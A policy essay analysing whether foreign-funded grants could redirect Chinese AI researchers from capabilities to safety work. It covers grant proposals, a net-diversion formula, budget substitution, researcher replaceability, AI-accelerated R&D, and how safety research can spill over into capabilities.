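AI Safety Hong Kong is a group of volunteers with other full-time jobs, and it had raised no money when it applied for between $20,000 and $85,000. With $20,000, it could continue its current activities for a year. These include monthly reading groups, which attract more than 40 registrations for 25 to 30 places, and online talks with an average live audience of over 50. The full $85,000 would also fund a conference for about 150 people in 2027. None of the money would pay salaries to the core team. The group also plans two five-week introductory courses with 10 to 15 participants each.

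The volunteers acknowledge several risks. People may come to the events because they like AI and never work on safety, and those who do may take jobs abroad. The group could also remain a small English-speaking circle that never reaches the mainland companies. For a funder who wants to redirect researchers, a further problem is that people can take an evening course without leaving their jobs. An engineer from Shenzhen could enjoy every session and go back to the same capabilities job with a better idea of what might go wrong.

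The amount AI Governance Exchange raised and the maximum AI Safety Hong Kong requested total less than $100,000. By the old salary guesses quoted earlier, that would pay about three new graduates for a year, or a star researcher on $3 million a year for less than two weeks.

### Who in China could receive the money

Concordia AI's annual report is the best guide to Chinese safety research. For the 2024 edition, Concordia looked at the last two or three names on each paper about the safety of advanced AI, since these people usually guided the work. It counted a research group as "key" if at least one member was listed there on three or more such papers within about a year. Only 11 groups qualified. The July 2026 edition identified 28, 20 of them at universities, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026).

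The number of papers has grown even faster. Chinese researchers published an average of six a month for most of 2023 and nearly 15 a month in the following half-year. They published around 36 in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026. The last two figures cover single months and could be unusual, but the host of The Cognitive Revolution also gives 50 to 60 a month for mid-2026. He puts the output of the United States and other English-speaking countries at between 50 and a few hundred. His estimate is loose, but it suggests that a foundation would be adding to an already active field.

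The 2024 edition describes some of these researchers' work. Yang Yaodong at Peking University wrote about aligning AI with society's values and about using weaker models to correct stronger ones. The natural-language group at Fudan University studied whether AI agents follow social norms and use software tools safely. The Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote test questions on subjects such as biological harm and cyberattacks. A team at ByteDance worked on making models forget things they had learned. Eight of the 11 groups had a senior safety author with a major research honour, such as a best-paper award at a leading conference, so a funder would be dealing with established scientists.

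The Shanghai AI Laboratory co-authored about one in ten of the papers in the 2026 edition, so it is an obvious candidate for a large grant. Its director, Zhou Bowen, is known for the idea that capability and safety should rise together, along a 45-degree line. Even if he is right, a foundation that funded the laboratory's safety work would have to watch for budget substitution, in which the laboratory cuts its own safety spending and uses the savings elsewhere. A foreign government might prefer an official partner such as the China AI Safety and Development Association, which describes itself as the country's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

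Concordia's paper counts do not show how many people work on safety full time, because one paper can have a dozen authors and a professor who publishes on safety one month may publish on faster training the next. A funder would need the number of full-time researchers to know how many more the field could absorb.

The field's present funders are even harder to identify. Since most of the groups are at universities, the universities presumably pay most of the senior staff. China has nothing like the American sector of independent safety nonprofits, according to The Cognitive Revolution. Nick Corvino wrote in an October 2026 essay, summarised by EconoTimes, that independent safety researchers in China have "basically no money". Nobody seems to have published a figure for how much they have. Charities and Red Cross bodies in China received donations worth 151 billion yuan in 2023, and 14.6 billion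 of that went to scientific research, but the statistics do not separate AI safety from other research. Companies gave more than three-quarters of the total, so an independent group looking for Chinese donors would often end up asking businesses, perhaps including those whose models it wanted to criticise.

A foreign funder could support these independent researchers, but paying for new posts at existing university groups would be simpler. Two graduate-level posts at each of the 28 groups would cost about $1.7 million a year, using the old guess of $30,000 per person. Recent students would probably fill most of them.

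The engineer might also be able to move into safety without foreign money. ByteDance has a new safety department, according to Concordia's newsletter, also called *AI Safety in China*. If her company opened one, she could transfer to it and keep her salary, colleagues and pension. That would be redirection if she stopped working on capabilities, but a foreign foundation would not have caused it.

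### Which proposals amount to redirection

None of these proposals and programmes requires anyone to leave capabilities work. The published plans are for building up the field of safety research or for cooperation among people who already work on safety. A small or private scheme that does require this could exist without publicity.

| Proposal or programme | Who pays | Who takes part, and where | Who gets the results | Type |
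|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel national grants | Each government, at home | Researchers in each country | Anyone, through journals | Field-building |
| Global safety and verification funds | Governments, philanthropists and companies | Independent researchers worldwide | States that want to check safety claims, among others | Field-building |
| US-Chinese safety institute | Both governments | Top researchers from around the world, at a site still to be chosen | Anyone, since the research is not secret | Cooperation |
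| Dialogues and exchanges of testing methods | Governments and private foundations | Officials and safety experts, at meetings | Both sides | Cooperation |
| Open publication and a working group | Existing employers | Officials, companies and safety groups | Everyone | Cooperation |
| Singapore bridging project | Individual donors | Two founders and the researchers they introduce | The people who attend | Cooperation |
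| Hong Kong volunteer group | The volunteers themselves, so far | Students and professionals in Hong Kong and online | The public | Field-building |

The classification is imperfect because two of the plans could redirect researchers as a side effect. The Venice funds would do so if they ever reached a third of all AI research spending, and a joint institute might hire a few capabilities researchers. Neither plan includes a way to count the people redirected.

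The omission is probably deliberate, or at least natural. The Venice statement asks states to treat safety as an area for cooperation, separate from their competition over capabilities. De Luca-Baratta likewise assumes that the two countries would keep competing to develop AI while working together on alignment. A redirection programme would ignore this separation by using safety funding to weaken the other side's capabilities research. Chinese officials who welcomed joint work on testing could reasonably feel deceived if they learned that the American side also judged that work by how many engineers DeepSeek had lost.

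The proposals that do call for researchers to switch from capabilities to safety work come from internet forums. One is the post mentioned earlier about offering top researchers large sums. These proposals suggest whom to hire and roughly what to offer, but a foundation would still have to work out the contract terms.

That contract would reverse the ISF's condition that scientists continue their existing research. The applicant would have to show that she had recently worked on capabilities, resign from that job, and agree not to return to such work during the grant. The foundation could verify her past work by looking for her name in the companies' technical reports, and her resignation by asking for a letter from her employer. It would be much harder to enforce her agreement not to return, because a university in Beijing has no good way of knowing whether its new researcher still helps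 her old colleagues at weekends.

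## Whether the money would reduce capabilities work

Suppose the foundation finds 100 researchers in China who will sign such a contract. Its annual report can then list 100 people in safety jobs, but the loss to capabilities research could be anything from almost nothing to nearly 100 people's work. A simple formula sets out what it depends on:

D = N × c × s × (1 − r)

D is net diversion, the researcher-years of capabilities work lost per year of funding. N is the number of researchers the foundation funds, c is the share of them who would otherwise have done capabilities work, s is the share of their time that actually moves to safety, and r is the share of the vacated work that somebody else takes over.

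The engineer in Beijing would have stayed at her company without the grant, so she counts fully towards c. She spends one day a week helping her old colleagues, which makes s 0.8, and other people take over 70% of the work she drops. Her grant therefore removes 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 researcher-years of capabilities work each year, or about three months.

### Students and company researchers

An open call to students would mostly reach people who were heading for other jobs. If a fifth of them would have gone into capabilities research (c = 0.2), and s and r are the same as for the engineer, 100 grants give 100 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 4.8 researcher-years a year. If the foundation instead hired 100 people from company labs, c might be 0.9, since a few would have been about to leave anyway, and the result would be 100 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 21.6.

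All these inputs are illustrative. The answer is very sensitive to r, which is also the hardest of the four to observe:

| Share of vacated work refilled (r) | Open call to students (c = 0.2) | Hiring from company labs (c = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 11.2 | 50.4 |
| 0.7 | 4.8 | 21.6 |
| 0.9 | 1.6 | 7.2 |

Hiring from companies diverts 4.5 times as much work per person as the student scheme, but company researchers also cost more. Using the old guess of $30,000 a year for a new graduate, the student scheme would cost $3 million a year, or $625,000 for each researcher-year of capabilities work prevented. Company hires would prevent capabilities work more cheaply only if they cost less than $135,000 a year each on average. Hiring someone who earns millions would be justified only if it prevented as much capabilities work as hiring many ordinary researchers.

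The loss of 21.6 people would be 4% of the 544 in the three Chinese companies' technical reports. If progress were proportional to the number of researchers, that loss would set the three companies back about two weeks a year, and the student scheme would set them back about three days.

### How budget substitution can cancel the gain

The formula assumes that the university spends its own money as it would have without the grant. Suppose it had already planned to pay for five of the 100 student posts. The grant frees that money, and the university uses it to bring five new people into research on faster training. This adds five researcher-years of capabilities work, more than the 4.8 that the student scheme removed.

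It would take 22 such posts to cancel the gain from hiring company researchers. A university is unlikely to have budgeted for 22 engineers at DeepSeek's salaries, which seems to lower the risk, but each of these larger salaries would also free up more money. If an engineer costs ten times as much as a graduate, a university that had planned to hire three engineers could use the savings to pay 30 graduates.

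Paying researchers directly, as the ISTC did, would not solve the problem, because the university still saves whatever it would have paid them itself. A funder could review the university's safety budgets for the previous few years and require that spending not fall during the grant. That would catch an outright cut, but not a planned increase that the university quietly dropped. The American auditors found that Russian and Ukrainian institutes used money meant for weapons scientists to keep their young staff, which suggests that directors will generally find a way to do what their institutes need.

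The safest recipient is one with no budget that a grant could free up for capabilities work, such as an independent safety group with almost no money. But such groups would probably hire people who already want to work on safety, and so draw few researchers away from capabilities work.

### What it costs to change a scientist's direction

The best evidence on c and s comes from American medicine. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) estimated how much money it takes to make scientists change their subject. Scientists seeking a grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American medical research, can propose almost any topic or answer a "request for applications", where the NIH has set aside money for a particular one.

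Myers compared each of these topics with scientists' earlier publications, using software that scored two texts as similar if they often used the same rare terms. Myers then estimated how a scientist's chance of applying depended on how close the topic was to their earlier work and how much money was available. A large fund attracts more applicants, which puts some people off. A simple comparison would therefore make scientists look less interested in money than they are, so Myers first predicted how many others would apply to each call and took that into account.

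Scientists responded to money, but closeness to their past work mattered far more. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity to a topic had roughly 100 times as much effect on the chance of applying as being at the 80th percentile. Myers's lecture slides, *The Economics of Science* (2024), put the elasticity at about 0.1, meaning that 10% more expected funding would move a scientist's next project about 1% further from their earlier work.

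Myers also estimated that a funder would have to offer about four times as much in expected grant money to make a scientist's next project one standard deviation less similar to their past work. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) reproduces the abstract of an early draft, in which the amount was an extra $1 million a year.

One standard deviation is a fairly short distance between research topics. In the paper's online appendix, Myers gives the example of a scientist whose last project tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. Testing a dengue vaccine in the same species would be a close next step. Testing a vaccine there against simian immunodeficiency virus, the monkey relative of HIV, would be about one standard deviation further away. If it takes four times the money to move a scientist from one monkey vaccine to another, moving an engineer from making training cheaper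 to studying how models behave under test would seem prohibitively expensive.

But the comparison probably overstates how much the engineer would need to be paid to switch. NIH grants mostly pay for a laboratory, so the fourfold increase is no guide to the salary she would want. Myers notes that single pieces of biomedical equipment often cost more than $100,000, and a scientist who changes subject may have to buy new ones. The engineer could keep most of her tools, since she would still be writing code and running experiments on language models. NIH staff also told Myers that they used these calls to fund areas where the agency had no active grants. Scientists may have avoided those areas because they found them dull, in which case it would take more money to draw them in. AI safety may be more attractive. On the other hand, the engineer would have to resign, whereas the medical scientists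 only had to write a different proposal.

What happened after scientists switched is more encouraging for a funder. Myers found that the changes of direction lasted, and that the targeted grants led to at least as many publications as the open ones. The scientists who applied for the targeted grants seem to have been more productive, perhaps by enough to cover the extra cost. If the same held in AI, the engineer might still be working on safety after her three years ended. Myers warns that the results apply to targeted calls on the scale at which the NIH used them, which was far smaller than an attempt to move all the researchers out of a field.

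Closeness also affects who would accept. An offer to everyone at a company would appeal most to people whose work was already close to safety, such as those who test models before release or train them to refuse dangerous requests. Many of these people do little capabilities research, so c would be lower among those who accept than in the company as a whole. The foundation could avoid this by turning them away and raising the offer until some of the people who make training cheaper accepted, but then it would be paying for the long moves that Myers found expensive.

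### Whether a change of subject helps a career

An engineer considering a move to safety research might reasonably worry about her career prospects as well as her pay. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) offers mixed evidence from scientists' careers during the rise of deep learning, the technique behind today's AI. After 2013, scientists who moved further from their earlier work published less, but their papers were cited more. Even so, most made only moderate changes. The engineer could therefore gain from moving to safety if the field keeps growing, but she might still prefer to stay where she is.

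Students seem easier to move because they have less to give up, but changing discipline can still hurt their prospects. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) finds that doctoral applicants who want to change discipline are less likely to be admitted, and that those who are admitted are less likely to graduate and no more likely to produce exceptional work. A letter of recommendation from someone who publishes in the new discipline seems to remove about three-quarters of the disadvantage in admissions. A machine-learning student who takes up AI safety is hardly changing discipline, so the penalty may be small. For a student of medical imaging or physics, an introduction to a safety professor at Peking University might help more than a larger stipend.

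### What Chinese engineers might accept

There is little direct evidence about Chinese engineers. In *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Lao Mein (2023) reported talking to coworkers in China about the risks of AI. The most common response was to say that the subject sounded interesting and that they "would consider jumping ship" if a company working on it paid a lot, then shrug and go back to work.

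This suggests that some Chinese engineers have no objection in principle to safety research, but it is very weak evidence that they would switch to it. It comes from one anonymous person's account of casual conversations with an unstated number of coworkers, and one reader complained at the time that the post had almost no evidence. Nobody had made the coworkers an offer. They were also imagining a job at a company, which is less risky than a three-year grant from a foreign foundation. The post dates from the spring of 2023, when Chinese companies were only starting to compete with ChatGPT, so the pay that would have tempted someone then might not now.

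Lao Mein's other observations are perhaps more useful to a funder. Lao Mein thinks many Chinese people regard working for charity as naive and an appeal to altruism would fail, so the offer would have to look like a good job. (Another commenter, who had not lived in China since 2015, replied that many young Chinese people do want to do good for the world.) Lao Mein also mentions bright students and recently laid-off researchers eager to join the next big thing. They would be cheap to hire, and some would otherwise have found capabilities jobs. But hiring a laid-off researcher takes nobody away from their former employer, and if another applicant fills the job a recruit would otherwise have taken, little capabilities work is lost.

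Researchers also choose jobs for reasons other than pay. In his lecture slides, Myers explains a model by the economist Scott Stern in which scientists who enjoy research will accept lower wages from an employer that lets them do it. An engineer who wants to publish under her own name might therefore take a university post that pays less than her company job. But her enjoyment of research could also keep her at the company if she finds capabilities work more fun and only the company has enough chips for her experiments.

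### Proposals to hire or persuade researchers

Some people on AI safety forums have proposed paying much more. In *Offer the world's most intelligent/capable/qualified people a ridiculous amount of money*, Greg Colbourn (2023) suggested paying about $5 million for a year's work on alignment. He wanted to make the offer to people such as the mathematician Terence Tao and the champion programmer Gennady Korotkevich, through a prestigious, invitation-only fellowship. He was open to contracts as short as three months and sums as high as $1 billion.

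Most of these people were not doing capabilities research, so c would be close to zero and the fellowship would be field-building. Colbourn's examples of people who had moved also fit Myers's results. Huawei had recruited four winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest prizes in mathematics, but all four kept working on subjects very close to their earlier research. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, began working on alignment after a serious offer from OpenAI. He had said earlier that it would take an absorbing technical problem to win him over, which suggests that an engineer might care about the content of the job as much as the salary.

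Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, objected that paying geniuses from other fields $5 million each would not produce great alignment work. He thought that people who excel in fields with quick feedback might do badly without it, and that the funders would be unable to tell good work from bad. Colbourn replied that somebody should at least test the idea. He had privately approached many people and organisations, but none would take it on, and by the time he published the proposal he thought a worldwide halt to developing human-level AI was more urgent.

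The post about convincing all capability researchers targeted the right people. It proposed giving 1,000 of the most respected AI researchers $1 million each to spend three months on alignment, with another $100 million for a solution that alignment researchers could not refute. The author expected them to fail, and thought that failing would make them more likely to believe the problem was hard and to tell their colleagues so.

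The plan would be poor value as a direct way to reduce capabilities work. Even if all 1,000 researchers came from capabilities research and nobody covered for them, $1 billion would remove 250 researcher-years, at $4 million per researcher-year, and then everyone would go back to work. The plan makes more sense if some of them change their minds for good. One commenter worried that people who suddenly received a million dollars might retire or take a long sabbatical, but a funder whose only aim was to slow capabilities research would welcome that.

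A harder objection to answer is that paying people to stop capabilities research gives others a reason to start. One commenter, who said he had stayed out of AI for years to avoid making things worse, jokingly asked for his own million. In China, a new graduate could join a capabilities team for a year to qualify for the grant. Companies might not create more posts, but they would have more applicants to choose from and could fill vacancies faster.

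Another commenter compared the scheme to paying slaveowners to free their slaves, which they considered a poor way to fight slavery. Someone replied that Britain had done this a generation before the United States abolished slavery after a civil war. The British example supports the scheme less than it seems to, because Parliament paid the owners as part of a law that abolished slavery in most of the empire, so they could not use the money to buy more slaves. Without a similar ban on capabilities research, a Chinese company that loses an engineer can hire another.

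Researchers might also relabel capabilities work as safety work. One reader of the 1,000-researcher plan expected all of them to come back with reasons to think they had solved alignment, without understanding why it was difficult. A researcher on a three-year grant would be more tempted to relabel her work, because her income depends on what she calls it. She could describe a faster way to train models as a cheaper way to build models for safety tests. If she spent half her time on that work, s would be at most 0.5, and the foundation might not notice for a year or two.

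Employers would react too. Large AI companies can outbid most foundations, so the engineer might use the foundation's offer to get a raise and stay where she is. Readers of the 1,000-researcher post expected managers to be furious and perhaps to threaten to fire anyone who accepted, although one thought such threats would only make staff more curious. Colbourn suggested paying employers to keep them happy, for instance by giving Tao's university $5 million alongside $10 million for Tao. This might work for a mathematics department, but an AI company would probably use the money to hire a replacement, so the foundation would have paid for both the engineer's departure and her replacement.

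A cheaper approach is persuasion. One plan posted on a forum was to talk to capabilities researchers one at a time, and to make safety so prestigious that capabilities work would seem like a job at an oil company. A critic calculated that this would take at least hundreds of thousands of hours, since more than 10,000 people had attended a single machine-learning conference in 2019. He added that several prominent researchers had already spent dozens of hours on the arguments and remained unconvinced. A supporter replied that fewer than 1,000 people were really advancing general capabilities. The supporter may well be right about the number, given how few people the Chinese technical reports list.

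The same critic made a more basic argument about diminishing returns. Suppose that each doubling of the people in a field adds about the same amount of progress, and that 10,000 people work on capabilities and 100 on safety. Moving one person from capabilities to safety shrinks the capabilities field by 0.01% and grows the safety field by 1%, so the effect on safety is about 100 times as large. If this is roughly correct, almost all the benefit of hiring the engineer comes from her safety research, and a student who could do it equally well would be much cheaper. The argument is weaker if a few people matter far more than the rest, because the foundation could then move a large part of the effective workforce by hiring ten of them.

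The safety field may also have trouble absorbing the newcomers. Supporters of the persuasion plan complained of too few mentors, and one recalled that a training course had accepted about 30 of 500 applicants. If 100 company engineers arrived at once, they might take supervisors' time away from students who would have become good safety researchers.

### How hard researchers are to replace

Some people in AI safety argue that the best capabilities researchers are close to irreplaceable, because few people advance the frontier and the best available candidate is often much better than the second best. Others argue that China trains large numbers of machine-learning graduates and that its companies can afford to recruit them. Both views can be right, because how easily a company can replace a researcher depends on who leaves.

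We can estimate r roughly by multiplying the successor's productivity, relative to that of the person who left, by the share of the grant period in which the successor is at work. Suppose the engineer's grant lasts 36 months, her post stays empty for four, and her successor is 80% as productive. Then r is 0.8 × 32/36, or about 0.71, close to the value in the worked cases. If she was one of the few people who understood how to keep a very large training run stable, the company might search for a year and hire someone half as good, and r would be 0.33. For a junior colleague whose equally good successor starts within a month, r is 0.97. The company loses 24 months of work when the specialist leaves and one month when the junior does, so 24 juniors would have to leave to cause the same loss, or more if we count the higher value of the specialist's work.

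A funder would therefore want to hire the people with the lowest r, but the people who accept an ordinary offer may disproportionately be those whose managers don't mind losing them.

The successor may also come from another Chinese AI company, which then has a vacancy to fill. If three companies in turn take four months each to fill a post, China loses 12 months of capabilities work, although the engineer's company loses only four. The chain ends when a company hires from outside capabilities research, most likely a new graduate, who after a few years may be as good as the engineer was. The supply of graduates therefore matters a great deal over the length of a grant, even if none of them could do her job today.

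A company that loses an engineer to safety research may not need to replace her. If chips limit how many experiments the company can run, her colleagues will use her share of the chips as soon as she leaves, and the number of experiments will stay the same. The company would still lose her ideas and her judgement about which experiments are worth running. If skilled people are scarcer than chips, her departure would slow the company's work more. A foundation could get some evidence about which is scarcer by asking engineers who have recently left whether they spent more time waiting for chips or for colleagues.

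### When AI systems do part of the research

By 2026 AI systems could do some of a departed researcher's work. The most detailed evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is an independent organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Its researchers had access to internal data at Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude. They spent 11 weeks on the assessment and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

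They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the contributions simply add, AI assistance provides 0.8 of the present pace of 2, or 40% of all progress. The exact multiple is uncertain. Lorica reports a range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the test results are analysed, and 1.4 when models from other companies are included. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a range of about 1.3 to 3. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind them to avoid helping its competitors.

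AI automation can make a redirection programme more or less effective. An engineer who directs a team of AI agents gets more done than she used to, so her company loses more when she leaves. But her colleagues can give her unfinished tasks to the same agents, which raises r. Suppose that AI doubles what each researcher produces. If r stays at 0.7, hiring 100 people from company labs would remove the equivalent of 43.2 researcher-years at the old level of productivity, twice the original 21.6. If AI also raises r to 0.85, the figure returns to 21.6. If r rises further, the programme is less effective than it was before automation.

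Which effect is larger depends on which work still requires people. Agents are best at tasks with clear answers, such as making a piece of training code run faster, and these tasks make up much of an engineer's present job. Anthropic has reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024, although writing code is only part of research. People who decide which research directions to pursue are probably harder to replace. A foundation that wanted to slow capabilities work would therefore have more reason than before to recruit senior researchers and less reason to recruit people who mainly write code.

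The evidence comes from one American company, and Chinese companies may be some way behind it in using AI for research. They are unlikely to stay behind for the whole of a three-year grant. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing over the next year. If r rose from 0.7 in the first year to 0.85 in the second and 0.95 in the third, the 100 company hires would remove 21.6, then 10.8, then 3.6 researcher-years. That is 36 in total, compared with 64.8 if nothing changed, and 60% of it would come in the first year. (Higher productivity would make each of those years worth more, but it would also let the remaining staff move faster.)

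A funder might respond by offering one-year contracts and renewing them only if they still seemed worthwhile. However, an engineer who has to resign from a permanent job would probably want higher annual pay for a one-year contract than for a three-year one.

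## Whether safety work can be kept apart from capabilities work

Even if the foundation's grants reduce capabilities research, the safety research they pay for could offset the reduction. In the earlier example, hiring 100 people from company labs reduced the three Chinese companies' capabilities work by about 4%. If one of the 100 then published a finding that made everyone who stayed about 4% more productive, the companies' capabilities work would return to its earlier level. For the student scheme, a gain of 0.9% would be enough. The finding would also keep helping the companies after the grants ended.

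How likely safety work is to stay separate from capabilities work depends on whether the two need different skills, whether they produce different results, and whether a funder can limit what people do with the results.

### The skills

At her company, the engineer in Beijing changes how a model trains, tests the change on a small version, and checks whether that version reaches the same quality with fewer chips. At the university, she would write pairs of tasks, one that looks like a test and one that looks like ordinary use, and check whether a model behaves differently on them. The jobs differ mainly in what she is trying to measure. In both, she writes code, waits for chips, reads papers from the same conferences, and spends much of the week working out why an experiment failed.

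Capabilities teams also use many alignment research tools. *Hunyuan-TurboS* (2025) describes how a team at the Chinese company Tencent trained a large language model. The team compared the model's answers with those of Tencent's other models, had a panel of AI models judge them under the supervision of human experts, and used the verdicts to decide what to train next. Someone who had spent three years judging models' answers for a safety project could probably do this job immediately.

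There seems to be no published count of people who move between safety and capabilities teams, so the evidence is indirect. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) observe in *Safetywashing* that people often treat a paper as safety research because a safety team released it, even when the same work with a new framing and different authors would be an ordinary capabilities paper. If they are right, some safety staff do capabilities work without changing jobs.

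Foreign-funded laboratories in China have also lost people and ideas to the wider industry. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of Microsoft Research Asia, which Bill Gates set up in 1998. Its first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI, and in 2015 one of the lab's teams introduced deep residual networks, a major advance in deep learning. Microsoft wasn't trying to keep its researchers out of capabilities work, but a foundation that was would find it hard to stop people and ideas from moving into industry in the same way.

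A Soviet weapons physicist's knowledge was easier to isolate. The details of a warhead's design were secret, and a civilian project such as monitoring radioactive pollution did not need them. He could also do little with them unless a government supplied plutonium or enriched uranium. The engineer's knowledge is partly in published papers and partly in her working habits, which she would keep using at the university. To return to capabilities work, she would need only a job with access to chips.

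This is less of a problem for company researchers than it seems. If the company replaces 71% of the engineer's work, as in the earlier estimate, it loses about 10 months of work over a 36-month grant. To make up for that within about four years of returning, she would have to be 20% more productive than if she had never left. That seems unlikely, because three more years of capabilities research would have taught her more about capabilities than safety research would.

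Students are more of a worry. Of the 100 students in the earlier example, 80 would not have gone into capabilities research, and the foundation would give them three years of experience with language models. Suppose that ten of the 80 then joined AI companies, which would otherwise have found other people to do 70% of their work. The ten would add a net three researcher-years of capabilities work each year. In a little under five years, they would cancel out the 14.4 researcher-years that the scheme had removed over its three years.

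### How safety results raise capabilities

RAND describes three routes by which safety research can make AI more capable. The most direct is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people choose the better of two answers. Developers train a second model to predict these choices, then adjust the main model to produce answers that the second model scores highly.

A safety researcher might use RLHF to make a model refuse to help build a bomb. But raters also prefer answers that are correct, clear and complete, so the same training makes the model more useful. The method also works for whatever values the raters hold. RAND points out that it can encourage a model to support freedom and equality or the ideology of the Chinese Communist Party. A foundation could reduce the gain in general usefulness by paying a university only for ratings of how models handle dangerous requests,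 but the university would still have built the software needed to train models to be more useful in general.

A test of dangerous capabilities can also be used to train a model in those capabilities. Suppose a safety team writes 500 tasks in which a model must break into a practice server, with a program that checks whether it succeeded. The team runs each task a few times and reports the success rate. A capabilities team could take the same files, run each task hundreds of times and train the model on the successful attempts. This kind of training needs many tasks and an automatic way to mark them, so the safety team has already done much of the hard work.

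Testers can also reveal methods for getting the best performance out of a model. They need such methods because a model may fail a test for lack of a good prompt, even if a skilled user could get it to succeed. Bucknall and colleagues mention the instruction to "think step by step", which greatly improved models' results on many tasks. Developers have since built it into the standing instructions of some reasoning models. Forecasting may carry a similar risk. One respondent to *Expert Survey* (2025), which asked about research priorities in AI safety, worried that work on predicting new abilities would enable dual-use advances that offset its benefits.

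The remaining way safety work can aid capabilities work is through interpretability, research into how a model works internally. Its findings sometimes give other people ideas for more efficient designs. RAND says this has happened in a few cases, including one in which research from an American safety-focused company influenced work at Tencent.

### From Anthropic to Tencent

In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of "induction heads", small mechanisms inside language models that find an earlier appearance of the current word and copy what came after it. If a story has mentioned "Inspector Zhou" and the word "Inspector" appears again, an induction head makes "Zhou" more likely to come next. Olsson's team argued that induction heads account for most of a model's ability to learn from the text it is given.

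Later that year, *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao et al., 2022) used the idea to improve the state space model, a rival to the transformer design behind most language models. A transformer's attention layers compare each word with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation they need. A state space model keeps a running summary instead, and its computation grows almost in proportion to length. But state space models were worse at language than transformers, and Fu and colleagues wanted to know why.

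Researchers turned the induction-head mechanism into a test in which a small model read 30 symbols and had to recall which one had followed a special marker. Attention scored 100%, while two existing state space models scored 35.6% and 6.8%. Guessing would score 5%. The researchers concluded that the state space models could not remember particular words or compare words across a text, so they designed a new layer, H3, to do both. It also scored 100%.

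H3 then did better than the older state space models on real text. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word, was 21.0, compared with 24.0 and 24.9 for those models and 20.6 for a transformer of similar size. A version with two attention layers beat the transformer, at 19.6. Larger models that combined H3 with attention generated text 2.4 times as fast as transformers.

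A year later, *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) combined H3's design with a standard part of the transformer and made what the model keeps in its summary depend on the current word. Gu and Dao, too, say they drew on the induction-head task. Mamba generated text about five times as fast as a transformer of similar size, and a version with three billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) matched transformers twice as large. In 2025 Tencent used a successor, Mamba2, in 57 of the 128 layers of Hunyuan-TurboS, a model with 560 billion parameters. Only seven of the layers are attention. Tencent reports that the model runs 1.8 times as fast as the company's previous one, which used only transformers.

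Interpretability deserves some credit for this, but probably not much. State space models already existed, and much of the speed came from algorithms that made better use of the chips. Tencent also kept some attention layers instead of relying entirely on the running summary. Researchers trying to learn why state space models were bad at language might well have thought of a memory test without Anthropic's help. The induction-heads study may have saved them a few months.

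RAND considers a similar argument, that China's researchers would eventually discover most of what American researchers know. It replies that a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if progress speeds up. Efficient designs are also particularly useful to Chinese companies that are short of advanced chips.

The case is somewhat reassuring for a foundation that wants to fund interpretability in Beijing. Tencent benefited from American safety research without any cooperation because the earlier papers were public. If the foundation paid for the same study at Peking University instead of in San Francisco, Tencent would learn about as much from the published version. The extra risk comes mainly from having more researchers, who will make more discoveries. But a Chinese company might also hear about a result from Peking University months before publication.

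### Measuring the overlap

A funder would like a way to tell whether a project is really about safety. Ren and colleagues tried to provide one for benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. They worried about "safetywashing", or presenting capability improvements as safety progress.

"Safetywashing" gave each of 26 chat models a capability score based on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics, medical knowledge and common sense. It rescaled the tests to have the same average and spread, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the 12 scores on which the models differed most. This sum was the capability score, and it captured about 71% of the variation in the test results. Llama-3 70B scored 4.58, for example, and a very small Qwen model scored −7.56.

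Then they checked whether the models that ranked high on capability also ranked high on each safety benchmark. They used Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. The formula assumes no ties. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety, the squared differences add up to 4, and ρ is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. ρ ranges from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

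Ren and colleagues treated anything below 0.4 as low. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another. Some of the results for safety benchmarks were higher than that:

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts correctly | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
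| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats social groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists attempts to get around its safeguards | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

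Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied were closely tied to general capability. They list Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, as an alignment benchmark, and its scores had a correlation of 0.62 with general capability. Tencent cites its model's place in the top seven there as evidence of strong performance.

Whether safety work stays separate from capabilities work can depend as much on how progress is measured as on the topic. Calibration research tries to make a model's confidence match its accuracy, so that answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. One common measure, the Brier score, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, because it rewards accuracy as well as calibration. A measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of 0.20. A university that had promised a better Brier score could meet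 its target by training a more accurate model, which is capabilities research.

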